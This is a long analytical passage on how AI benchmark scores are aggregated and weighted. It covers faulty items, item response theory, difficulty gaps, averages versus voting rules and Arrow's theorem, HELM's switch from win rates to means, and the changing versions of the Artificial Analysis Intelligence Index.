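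In coding benchmarks, tests can be too lenient or too strict. *UTBoost* (2025) added missing tests to SWE-bench Verified, which changed 11 of 45 ranks. *SWE-ABS* (2026) went further and rejected about 20% of the repairs that had passed, which changed the ranks of four of the top five entries. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examined tests that were too strict. If every repair that might have failed because of them counted as a success, the third-placed entry would move to first and one of those tied for sixth would move to second. The new top three would have 439, 438 and 437 successes, so their order would be no more reliable than the old one.

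Other corrections barely affect the ranking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed only the SWE-bench Verified tasks with major faults. Scores rose by about five points, but most entries in the top 15 moved by no more than two places. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) found that, on one image benchmark, up to 48% of the answers officially marked wrong for a model were acceptable. Correcting four such benchmarks swapped only one neighbouring pair of models on two of them and none on the others, though with four models there was little room for change. Faults that affect all models about equally lower the scores without changing the ranking.

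Rewriting flawed questions can introduce new flaws. According to *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), Balepur and colleagues had language models rewrite flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic check found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions.

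### Choosing items by difficulty and discrimination

People who design exams for humans have long used statistics to decide which questions to keep. They measure an item's difficulty and its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. A simple measure of discrimination is the correlation between scores on the item and total scores on all the other items. Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 for one MMLU item. For others it was near zero or negative, and the models that did best on the rest of the test tended to fail them. That can be a sign of a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

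Item response theory estimates these properties together with the models' abilities. It fits each item with the same curve that Epoch AI fits to whole benchmarks, using the item's discrimination a as the slope. If a model passes an item with probability P, the item gives a²·P·(1 − P) of information about the model's ability. For an item with a = 2, this equals 1 when the model's ability matches the item's difficulty. A model two units stronger passes 98% of the time, and the information falls to 0.07. An item with a = 0.5 gives at most about 0.06. A test designer can therefore drop items that give little information at the ability level of interest.

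Weighting by discrimination changes what a developer gains from each item. If each item's discrimination a is known, a model's answers affect its estimated ability only through the sum of its item results, each multiplied by that item's a. In effect, a replaces the weight v in the linear score. Truong and colleagues prove that a plain total contains all the information in the answers about ability only if all items discriminate equally.

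Truong and colleagues also use the theory to find faulty items. If a benchmark measures a single ability, results on any two items should be positively correlated across models. They picked the 50 items that fitted this pattern worst in each of nine benchmarks and asked experts to check them. In one benchmark, 84% of the 50 had flaws, but because these items were selected as likely to be faulty, that figure doesn't estimate the benchmark's overall error rate. They acknowledge that a sound item can also fit badly if it tests an unusual skill. Removing misfits without a human check could therefore narrow a benchmark to whatever most of its items measure.

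Like effective weight, discrimination depends on which models are in the pool. On SWE-bench Verified, Liu and colleagues found that items on which the top ten models all agree have higher average discrimination (2.52) than items that separate those models (1.82). The items with full agreement distinguish weak models from strong ones but don't help rank the top ten. Keeping only the most discriminating items would therefore retain many that are no use for comparing the leading models.

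A shorter test costs less to run and can still rank models in much the same order. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) pooled items from existing leaderboards, ranked the models on each item and estimated each model's strength from those rankings, without using item response theory. The final order stayed close to the order by average score even with 95% of the results missing, which could make testing up to 20 times cheaper. However, agreement across a wide pool of models is weak evidence of agreement on the order of the top few. Because the method was judged against the average score, it also reproduces any bias in that average.

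An adaptive test chooses each new item to suit the model's estimated ability. Different models then answer different items, so comparing their scores depends on accurate estimates of item difficulty.

Shortening a fixed test also gives each remaining item more weight. In a plain average over 25 items instead of 500, each item is worth 4 points instead of 0.2, so a single wrong answer key can change a model's score by 4 points.

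None of these statistics measure whether an item matters to anyone. A question about an obscure chess opening might separate today's models very well, while a question about a dangerous drug interaction might not separate them because they all answer it correctly. If a benchmark kept only the chess question, developers would have a reason to work on chess openings.

Defenders of item selection can reply that experts should first decide what the test covers, and statistics should then help choose among the relevant items. They can add that a question every model passes can't help a buyer choose between models, however important the question is. I find this convincing for comparing finished models but less so for guiding training, because a developer has little reason to protect an ability that the score no longer measures.

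Vendrow and colleagues propose keeping easy benchmarks and cleaning them until a perfect score is possible. They argue that because people retire benchmarks once models reach 90% or 95%, developers have no incentive to fix the remaining failures. Some of those failures were real model errors. In January 2025, when given a simple question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" is full of ink, most of the models they tested wrongly answered that "it" was the pen.

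### Difficulty levels with no items

A benchmark can also lack items at the difficulty level where a model is improving. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place each item on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. An average score gives the most weight to the difficulty levels with the most items. The researchers estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks with item response theory, in most cases from the results of 12 models of widely varying ability.

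A benchmark's mix of easy and hard items may differ from a chosen target, such as the mix of questions that users ask. W measures this difference as the average distance that items would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the target. If the gap between two models changes with difficulty at a rate of at most L, the benchmark misstates their gap under the target by at most L × W. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, has a W of 0.164 when the target is an even spread of difficulty. With an L of 0.5, it could misstate the gap by up to about 8 points.

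Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulty. Sun and colleagues defend the even spread only as a default when nobody knows which difficulties matter. A benchmark for a particular use could reasonably have mostly easy items, so a more precise version of the reply about relevance is that the target should be chosen before the items.

They also looked for gaps, which are stretches of the scale with no items. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, has a gap covering 18% of the scale, and its five largest gaps together cover half. HumanEval, a coding test, has a gap of 16.5% despite having 164 items. Developers often use AIME to monitor training. If a model improves only within a gap, its score may hardly change, and the developer may abandon a training method that was working.

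Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement covers a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap between items, no statistical test can be relied on to detect it, however often the developer repeats the benchmark. In the worst case, the improvement lies entirely within the gap, and the test detects it no more often than it raises false alarms. Real improvements probably extend to slightly easier and harder problems, though, and the main evidence is the measured gaps rather than training runs in which a benchmark missed real progress.

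To fill the gaps, they had a language model rewrite existing items, tested the new versions on other models to estimate their difficulty, and had people review the ones they kept. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks shrank the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. They also expanded the 2024 AIME set from 30 problems to 50, so each original problem counts for 2 points instead of 3.3.

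## How averages, ranks and votes can pick different winners

The winner can depend on the rule that combines the task scores, even when every item is sound, no results are missing and everyone agrees that all tasks matter equally. The invented scores below, each out of 100, are for three models on five tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 55 | 55 | 20 | 95 | 95 |
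| Model Q | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Model R | 62 | 62 | 62 | 40 | 40 |

Six common rules produce three different winners.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 64.0 | 60.0 | 53.2 | P |
| Geometric mean | 55.9 | 60.0 | 52.0 | Q |
| Harmonic mean | 46.5 | 60.0 | 50.8 | Q |
| Median | 55 | 60 | 62 | R |
| Mean win rate (same ranking as Borda count) | 40% | 50% | 60% | R |
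| Pairwise majority (rivals beaten) | 0 | 1 | 2 | R |

### Means and medians

The arithmetic mean of a model's scores y1 to ym on m tasks is

(y1 + y2 + ... + ym) / m

P wins under this rule because its 35-point leads over Q on tasks 4 and 5 outweigh its deficits on the other three. A large gain counts in full on any task, so a model that excels at two tasks can come first despite doing poorly on a third.

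The geometric mean is the mth root of the product of the scores:

(y1 · y2 · ... · ym)^(1/m)

The harmonic mean, the rule that *PRISM-VLM* uses, is

m / (1/y1 + 1/y2 + ... + 1/ym)

The geometric and harmonic means both equal the arithmetic mean when all the scores are the same. When the scores differ, both fall below it, and the harmonic mean falls further. Q, which has no weak task, wins under both. The harmonic mean also rewards improvement on weak tasks more than the geometric mean does. One more point on P's weakest task adds about 1.1 to P's harmonic mean and 0.5 to its geometric mean.

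A single zero score makes both the geometric mean and the harmonic mean zero. On a leaderboard that counts chance performance as zero, a model that guesses on one task would therefore tie with a model that guesses on all of them. The geometric mean does have the advantage of ranking models the same way whatever scale each task uses. Marking one task out of 10 instead of 100 divides every model's geometric mean by the same factor.

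The median is the middle score when the scores are in order. R's median is 62 and would still be 62 if R scored zero on tasks 4 and 5. Using the median protects a ranking from one or two broken benchmarks, but it also lets a developer neglect almost half the tasks, and most improvements don't change the median.

### Counting wins

Other rules use only the order of the models on each task. The Borda count gives a model one point for every rival it beats on a task and adds up the points. If there are n models and a model beats b1 rivals on the first task, b2 on the second and so on, its total is

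b1 + b2 + ... + bm

The mean win rate divides this total by the highest possible one:

(b1 + b2 + ... + bm) / (m · (n − 1))

The two therefore always rank models identically, as *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out. R wins with a two-point lead over Q on three tasks, although it comes last by 20 points on the other two.

Ranking also evens out the influence of tasks. If there are no ties, n models receive the same set of points on every task, from 0 to n − 1, whether their scores lie between 60 and 62 or between 20 and 95. Dividing each task's scores by their standard deviation has a similar effect, and it can also exaggerate gaps that are due to chance.

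Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. One model beats another if it scores higher on more tasks. A model that beats every rival in this way is called a Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied such contests. R is one, since it beats both P and Q by three tasks to two. (Leaderboards built on users' votes also start from pairs, but they usually fit a strength score to all the votes.)

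The choice of rule would affect which improvement P's developer pays for. Suppose the developer can afford either ten more points on task 3 or eight more on task 1. Ten points on task 3 would raise P's geometric mean from 55.9 to 60.6, just above Q's, but would not improve its median, win rate or pairwise majority results. Eight points on task 1 would raise P's score there from 55 to 63, one point above R's. P would then lead on the median, win rate and pairwise majority as well as the arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean would reach only 57.4, still below Q's. The rules also differ in how much a developer can gain by training a model for a few chosen tasks.

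### How a weaker model can change the winner

Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks. With no other models in the table, A leads by 3 Borda points to 2. Then somebody adds model C, which loses to B on every task but beats A on the two tasks where B beats A. First place on a task is now worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0.

| | Points on each of tasks 1–3 | Points on each of tasks 4–5 | Total |
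|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

B now ranks above A, although neither model has changed. B's developer could cause this without intending to cheat, by releasing a smaller model trained on the same data. The smaller model would probably lose to B everywhere and be relatively strong where B is strong.

The new order can be defended because C's results show that A is weak enough on tasks 4 and 5 to lose even to a poor model, which comparing A with B alone could not show. Adding C restores some of the information about score gaps that is lost in ranking. But how much it restores depends on which models are in the table, whereas the actual scores show the gaps directly.

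Adding C does not change how A and B compare under an arithmetic mean or pairwise majority. A still beats B by three tasks to two and beats C by the same margin, so pairwise majority picks A, whereas Borda picks B.

Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in results from HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University. They ranked models on each MMLU subject by averaging their ranks on accuracy, speed and brevity. In high school world history, adding Llama 2 to a table of 15 models dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth. Llama 2 was the least accurate model in the table but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

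### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority has a different problem, which Gordienko and colleagues illustrate with another MMLU subject, formal logic. The table lists three models from best to worst on each measure.

| | Accuracy | Speed | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three.

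The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule based on rankings has some defect of this sort. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. If there are at least three models and several tasks, no rule that works only from the task rankings can meet all of these conditions:

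- It produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If one model beats another on every task, it ranks above it overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- No single task always decides the ranking.

Borda violates the third condition, as the example with model C showed. Pairwise majority meets the third condition but can produce a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, which violates the first. A rule that copies the ranking on one task meets the first three conditions but violates the fourth.

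The theorem does not apply to averages, because they use the sizes of the scores. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt object that, besides giving outsized influence to tasks with widely spread scores, an average gives more credit for improving on tasks where progress is easier.

### Tasks that disagree make rankings unstable

Zhang and Hardt also measured how fragile existing rankings are. Their diversity measure is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. To measure sensitivity, they looked at changes that should be irrelevant and searched for the one that most disturbs the final ranking.

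On benchmarks that use averages, the irrelevant change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. In expectation, this shrinks the gaps between models on that task but keeps their order. It affects the average in the same way as cutting the task's weight, so in practice the test measures how much a ranking depends on the weights. The table gives results for GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older sets of language-understanding tests, and for the first Open LLM Leaderboard.

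| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs of models reversed | Largest move by one model (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

These are worst cases, in which a task could lose 99% or more of its correct answers and almost drop out of the average. A milder version kept at least half the answers in every task, which is equivalent to letting the weights differ by up to a factor of two. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, this still reversed 13% of pairs and moved one model by 45% of the maximum.

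Across the benchmarks that use averages, diversity correlated at 0.96 with the share of pairs reversed and at 0.77 with the largest move. No real benchmark did much better than a straight line between two artificial extremes, one made of a single task copied 100 times and the other of 100 tasks with random scores. Including these artificial benchmarks in the comparison probably makes the correlations look stronger.

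The Open LLM Leaderboard's diversity is also partly due to Zhang and Hardt using only the top 100 of thousands of models. Models near the top of an average have similar totals, so those that are strong on one task tend to be weaker on another. In a wider pool, the tasks' rankings would probably be more similar.

For the eleven benchmarks that use mean win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones to see how much the order could change. The correlations with diversity were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of these benchmarks, at least one model could move by half the maximum distance or more. However, seven of the eleven come from HEIM, which tests 26 image generators, so the top fifth is about five models and half the maximum move is only two places.

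Stability alone doesn't make a benchmark good, since a single task copied 100 times is perfectly stable. When tasks rank models the same way, almost any weights give the same overall ranking. The weights have the most influence on what developers improve when tasks rank models differently, because developers then often have to choose between abilities.

### When majority voting works

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real results follow patterns. Gordienko and colleagues examine three patterns under which pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions. Two of the three also require an odd number of voters.

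- Single-peaked rankings: it is possible to line up the models, for example by size, so that each voter has a favourite spot and likes models less the further they are from it.
- Group-separable rankings: any set of three or more models splits into two groups such that each voter ranks one whole group above the other. Voters may disagree about which group is better.
- Near-unanimous rankings: any two voters disagree about at most one pair of models.

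Their main experiment used measures as voters instead of tasks. It took six measures that HELM records for each MMLU subject, four of accuracy and two of efficiency. The researchers tried 83 sets of models, most containing three to five models, and combined each set with every selection of three or more measures. In 46.5% of these combinations, at least one of the three patterns held on all 57 subjects. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings.

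The result depends heavily on the measures. With three voters, the figures were as follows.

| Voters | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy measures | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The top row offers little reassurance, because the accuracy measures mark the same answers and differ mainly in how much stray text or formatting they tolerate. One of them would be enough to rank the models without a vote. The bottom row is more informative. On the subject of human aging, accuracy, speed and brevity each favour a different model, but the majority vote still gives a consistent ranking. GPT-4's June 2023 version wins, ranking first on brevity and second on accuracy and speed.

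Gordienko and colleagues also report majority cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is compatible with the high success rates, because a subject counts if a search finds at least one set of models and measures that produces a cycle.

The patterns were rarer outside HELM, appearing in only four of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning results. Majority voting still produced a consistent ranking on 40 of the 80, because the patterns guarantee such a ranking but aren't required for one. Another 21 had a Condorcet winner but no full ranking. For most of the rest, the researchers could still offer a shortlist, the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it. These results don't show how often majority voting would work if the voters were, for example, mathematics, translation and coding tasks.

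### Real leaderboards under other rules

In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) re-ranked the models on GLUE, SuperGLUE and VALUE, a video-and-language benchmark, under eight voting rules, including the Borda count and a search for a Condorcet winner. The table describes the other six.

| Rule | How it picks a winner |
|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places |
| Dowdall | Most points, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on |
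| Threshold | Fewest last places, then fewest places in the bottom two, and so on |
| Baldwin | Removes the model with the lowest Borda total, recounts and repeats |
| Copeland | Most rivals beaten by majority, minus rivals lost to |
| Minimax | Smallest worst defeat against any rival |

On GLUE, two of the eight rules differed from the averages on which model won. Three did on VALUE and seven on SuperGLUE, where the count includes ties and there was no Condorcet winner.

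The choice of rule also affected whether models ranked above people. A model had the highest arithmetic mean on both GLUE and SuperGLUE, ahead of the human baseline. On GLUE, counting first places (plurality) or using Dowdall's points moved the human baseline up 13 places to second, because people had the best results on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, people came first under plurality, Dowdall and Copeland. A developer could therefore truthfully announce a better-than-human average while people still beat its model on most tasks.

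Rofin and colleagues report surprisingly low correlations between whole rankings, such as 0.41 between Borda and the arithmetic mean on GLUE's 30 systems. That figure is hard to reconcile with their other results, which show the same seven systems at the top and the same seven at the bottom under both rules. For the correlation to be 0.41, the two rules would have to disagree on the order of almost four-fifths of the pairs within the top seven, the middle sixteen and the bottom seven. The changes of winner are therefore better evidence that the choice of rule matters.

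They also started with two random systems and added the others one by one to see whether the earlier ones changed order. On GLUE, this happened about nine times per run under Dowdall, eight under Borda and three under Copeland, but never under the averages.

Task weights can change the winner under voting rules too. On SuperGLUE, 10 of the 22 systems could become the Condorcet winner under some choice of weights. Google's T5 did so when two reading-comprehension measures each received half the weight. A developer free to choose the weights therefore has a fair chance of finding some that put its own model first.

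Even a single rule can produce different winners, depending on how the tasks are grouped. In another test, Rofin and colleagues compared seven small models on performance, energy and time use, and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance, but DistilBERT came first in a weighted Borda count over all the measures. When they instead ranked the models within each of the three areas and then combined those rankings with the same weights, ALBERT won.

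### Why HELM changed its rule

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) launched HELM in November 2022, and its early general leaderboards ranked models by mean win rate. Liang, Mai and colleagues explained this choice in *HELM Lite* in December 2023. Their leaderboard scored exam questions by exact match, short answers by word overlap and translation by a separate measure. They wrote that an average of these scores would be easy to understand but "dubious semantically". Win rates avoid this problem because beating another model means the same thing whatever the units. They acknowledged that a mean win rate has no meaning on its own, since it depends on all the models in the comparison.

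In March 2025 CRFM launched a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, and switched from the mean win rate to the arithmetic mean. Stanford CRFM (2025) explained that win rates depend on which models are compared and that small differences in scores can reverse ranks. The leaderboard compared 22 models on five tests. If ten of them are within a point of each other on one test, a one-point gain could take the lowest of the ten past the other nine and add almost nine percentage points to its mean win rate. The same gain adds 0.2 points to its mean score. Win rates therefore give developers a reason to work on crowded tests, where small gains pass many rivals, but no reason to extend a lead.

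The original objection to averaging had also become weaker. Four of the five tests used a form of accuracy, and CRFM converted the fifth, a rating from 1 to 10, to a scale from 0 to 1. A shared scale still doesn't give tests equal influence, as the first results showed. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674, mainly because of its high score on Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad mathematics. Claude led on two of the other tests, and Palmyra-X-004 and DeepSeek v3 led on one each. Gemini would have lost its lead if it had scored 2.5 points lower on Omni-MATH alone.

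Both arguments are reasonable for their own leaderboards. Ranks suit measures in different units, and means suit scores on a common scale, especially if readers want to compare results published at different times. Stanford CRFM kept the mean for later work, including *HELM Arabic* (2025), which it produced with the company Arabic.AI. The rule hardly mattered there, because Arabic.AI's model had the highest score on six of the seven tests. HELM has been in maintenance mode since 1 June 2026, according to CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

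## How one widely used index changed its contents and weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index whose rankings VentureBeat describes as closely watched by developers and business buyers. The index is still a weighted average of test scores, but the company has replaced almost all of the tests. Version 3.0, from September 2025, had ten tests, and none of them remained in its original form by version 5.0.1, in November 2026.

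### What went in and what came out

The table gives the nominal weights in four versions. Each row covers successive editions of a test, such as HLE and its cleaned-up successor HLE-Diamond. Version 4.0 gave 25% to each of four categories (agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general), and the tests in that version are marked "included".

| Test | What the model does | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.0.1 |
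|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Produces office documents for 44 occupations | included | 20% | 10% | – |
| AA-Briefcase | Works on multi-week business projects | – | – | 15% | 15% |
| τ-Bench | Handles customer-service conversations | included | 14% | 5% | – |
| AutomationBench-AA | Runs workflows across business apps | – | – | – | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench | Does computing jobs by typed commands | included | 16% | 10% | 10% |
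| FrontierCode | Changes real open-source software | – | – | – | 15% |
| SciCode | Writes scientific code | included | 8% | 10% | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Does research computing by typed commands | – | – | – | 15% |
| CritPt | Solves research-level physics problems | included | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| HLE | Answers expert-level questions | included | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | included | 6% | – | – |
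| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recalls facts | 6.25% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoids giving wrong answers | 6.25% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | – | – | 10% | 5% |
| AA-LCR | Reasons over long texts | included | 6% | 5% | – |
| IFBench | Follows detailed instructions | included | – | – | – |

The index moved from version 3.0 to 4.0 in January 2026, mainly because of saturation. The new version dropped MMLU-Pro, the mathematics contest AIME 2025 and the coding test LiveCodeBench. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives scores of about 97% for GPT-5.2 on AIME and 90% for Gemini 3 Pro on MMLU-Pro. The replacements were GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt. The best model at the time scored under 12% on CritPt.

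In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) presented version 4.1 as a shift towards agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job in many steps. The agents category rose from 25% to 34% of the index. Artificial Analysis removed IFBench because it no longer distinguished between the leading models.

In version 4.2, released in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated and gave a new reason for its other changes, which was to stop developers gaming the index. It raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 18% in version 4.1 to 40%. Later that month, version 4.3 replaced the customer-service test with AutomationBench-AA, which has 657 private tasks. Artificial Analysis put the new private share of the index's weight at 45%.

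A private test stops developers from training on its exact questions, but they can still train on similar tasks. The company publishes sample tasks for AA-Briefcase, and for CritPt only the solutions are private. Keeping questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for wrong answers, which they were able to do with MMLU.

Version 5.0, in October, returned to four equal categories and removed four tests, including GDPval-AA, which had carried the most weight in June. Changes this fast make it risky for a developer to train for one test, but they also make the index harder to follow over time. The company said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches. Version 5.0.1 only regraded the physics problems, and Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* already lists version 5.0.2.

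Even with equally weighted categories, the index can give some kinds of work more weight than others. Tests in which the model acts as an agent made up 50% of version 4.1, 40% of version 4.2 and 60% of version 5.0.1. Terminal-Bench is in the coding category and Terminal-Bench-Science is in the science category, but both use the same agent software and the same pass-or-fail marking. Together they make up a quarter of the index, so a developer that makes its model better at working through typed commands can raise its score in both categories.

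The weights of individual items differ far more. CritPt has 40 problems and makes up 10% of the index, so each problem is worth 0.25 index points. A Terminal-Bench-Science task is worth 0.21 points, a FrontierCode task 0.11 and an HLE-Diamond question 0.01. One CritPt problem counts as much as 75 questions in the accuracy half of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions.

### The same models under new versions

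Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model from February 2026, scored 57 under version 4.0. In April, that score tied it for first place with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026). Under version 4.1 it scored 46. A later edition of Artificial Analysis' page on the model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, gives a score of 30 and lists tests that fit version 4.3.

Other models' scores fell by different amounts between versions 4.0 and 4.1. In the table, the version 4.0 scores for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 come from the launch report by Artificial Analysis (2026). The other version 4.0 scores come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces the ranking.

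| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | 11 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | 11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | 8 |

Gemini went from four points behind Claude Opus 4.8 to ten points behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from about two points behind MiMo-V2.5-Pro to two points ahead.

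Both the tests and the weights changed in June, so the totals alone can't show which change lowered the scores. For Gemini, we can roughly separate the two effects using the component scores. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a page on the site AI Benchmark Model, lists most of the model's results from the version 4.0 period, and Artificial Analysis' launch report, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), has the rest. The next table applies the version 4.1 weights to those old results. We assume that Artificial Analysis converted the GDPval-AA rating of 1316 to a percentage with the formula it now uses for AA-Briefcase.

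| Test, in its 4.0 edition | Gemini's score | Weight in 4.1 | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 40.8% | 20% | 8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 53.8% | 16% | 8.6 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 95.6% | 14% | 13.4 |
| HLE | 44.7% | 12% | 5.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 53% | 8% | 4.2 |
| SciCode | 58.9% | 8% | 4.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% | 6% | 5.6 |
| AA-LCR | 72.7% | 6% | 4.4 |
| CritPt | 18% | 6% | 1.1 |
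| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 50% | 4% | 2.0 |

These add up to about 57.6, close to Gemini's old score of 57.2, so the new weights alone would hardly have changed its total. Nearly all of the 11-point fall came from replacing GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom with newer editions.

The new edition of GDPval-AA probably explains only a small part of the fall. Ratings for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 dropped by roughly 250 points between the two editions. If Gemini's rating dropped by the same amount, Gemini lost 2.5 index points on this test and about nine on the other two. The customer-service test is the most likely cause, because Gemini scored 96% on the old edition. If its Terminal-Bench score stayed the same, its customer-service score must have fallen to about 30%.

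The change in weights did matter indirectly. GDPval-AA and the customer-service test had a combined weight of 25% in version 4.0 and 34% in version 4.1, so the harder tests lowered Gemini's score more than they would have under the old weights. A developer whose model did well on the new customer-service test gained from both the change in tests and the change in weights.

Version 4.1.1, released in August, kept the weights. It mainly changed the AI models that grade the answers, and it also adopted a corrected edition of the customer-service test. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2, from Meta, gained 2.7 points, more than twice the lead with which Claude Opus 4.8 had taken first place in May. The company had estimated a margin of error of under 1% when it released version 4.0, based on repeated runs of some models,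 but repeated runs with the same grader can't reveal errors that the grader makes every time.

Replacing tests can also widen the score gaps between leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 scores of 60, 59 and 57 in July. Under version 4.3 they scored 50, 47 and 44, according to Artificial Analysis's announcement. Their order stayed the same, but the gap between first and third doubled from 3 points to 6. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, a weaker model, fell from 42 to 26 between versions 4.1 and 4.3.

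The change from version 3.0 to 4.0 had already reversed the order of two models near the top. On the older version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, also from DeepLearning.AI. On version 4.0, Gemini 3 Pro scored 48 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 49, as the news site The Decoder reported when that version came out.

Scores from two versions of the index can be compared only if the company runs the same model on both. Claude Opus 5 scored 51 under version 4.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 57 under version 4.0, so someone who compared headline numbers across versions could conclude that AI had got worse during 2026. Raschka (2026), who shows the index beside model descriptions in an online gallery, therefore stores the version and date with every score.

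### What earns full marks within a task

A test's marking rule determines which improvements raise a model's score, and the test's weight determines how much that score counts in the index. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 marking criteria, about 13 per task. An attempt counts only if it meets every criterion for its task.

Suppose a model meets each of 13 criteria with the same probability, independently of the others. At 90% per criterion, it meets all 13 in 0.9^13, or 25%, of attempts. At 95%, it does so in 51%. That improvement raises an average over criteria by five points but doubles an all-or-nothing score. Improving from 40% to 60% per criterion barely raises the all-or-nothing score, because even at 60% the model meets all 13 criteria only about once in 770 attempts.

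This rule suits work in which one wrong figure makes a report useless. It gives developers a strong reason to remove the last few errors from answers that are already good, and little reason to turn bad answers into mediocre ones. It also makes errors in the marking matter more. If one of 13 criteria is wrong, a model that does everything properly gets zero for the task.

The headline scores can exaggerate the gap between models. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on GDP.pdf and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, these scores would mean the models met about 92% and 90% of them. Failures probably cluster in the hardest documents, so the true shares may be lower.

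FrontierCode mixes the two approaches. A code change scores zero if the model copied it from a solution it looked up, or if it fails any "blocking" check, one whose failure would stop a maintainer from accepting the change. Other changes get partial credit on a weighted list of criteria. A developer must first get its model past the blocking checks, and can then raise the model's score by improving quality.

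AutomationBench-AA uses a similar gate for harmful actions. Each task has objectives and guardrails, which are conditions the agent must not break. If the agent breaks any guardrail, it scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it achieved.

The penalty grows with the amount of work the agent has already done. Suppose an agent has achieved k of n objectives and is considering a step that would achieve one more but has a probability r of breaking a guardrail. Stopping earns k/n. Continuing earns (1 − r)(k + 1)/n on average, which is better whenever

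r < 1/(k + 1)

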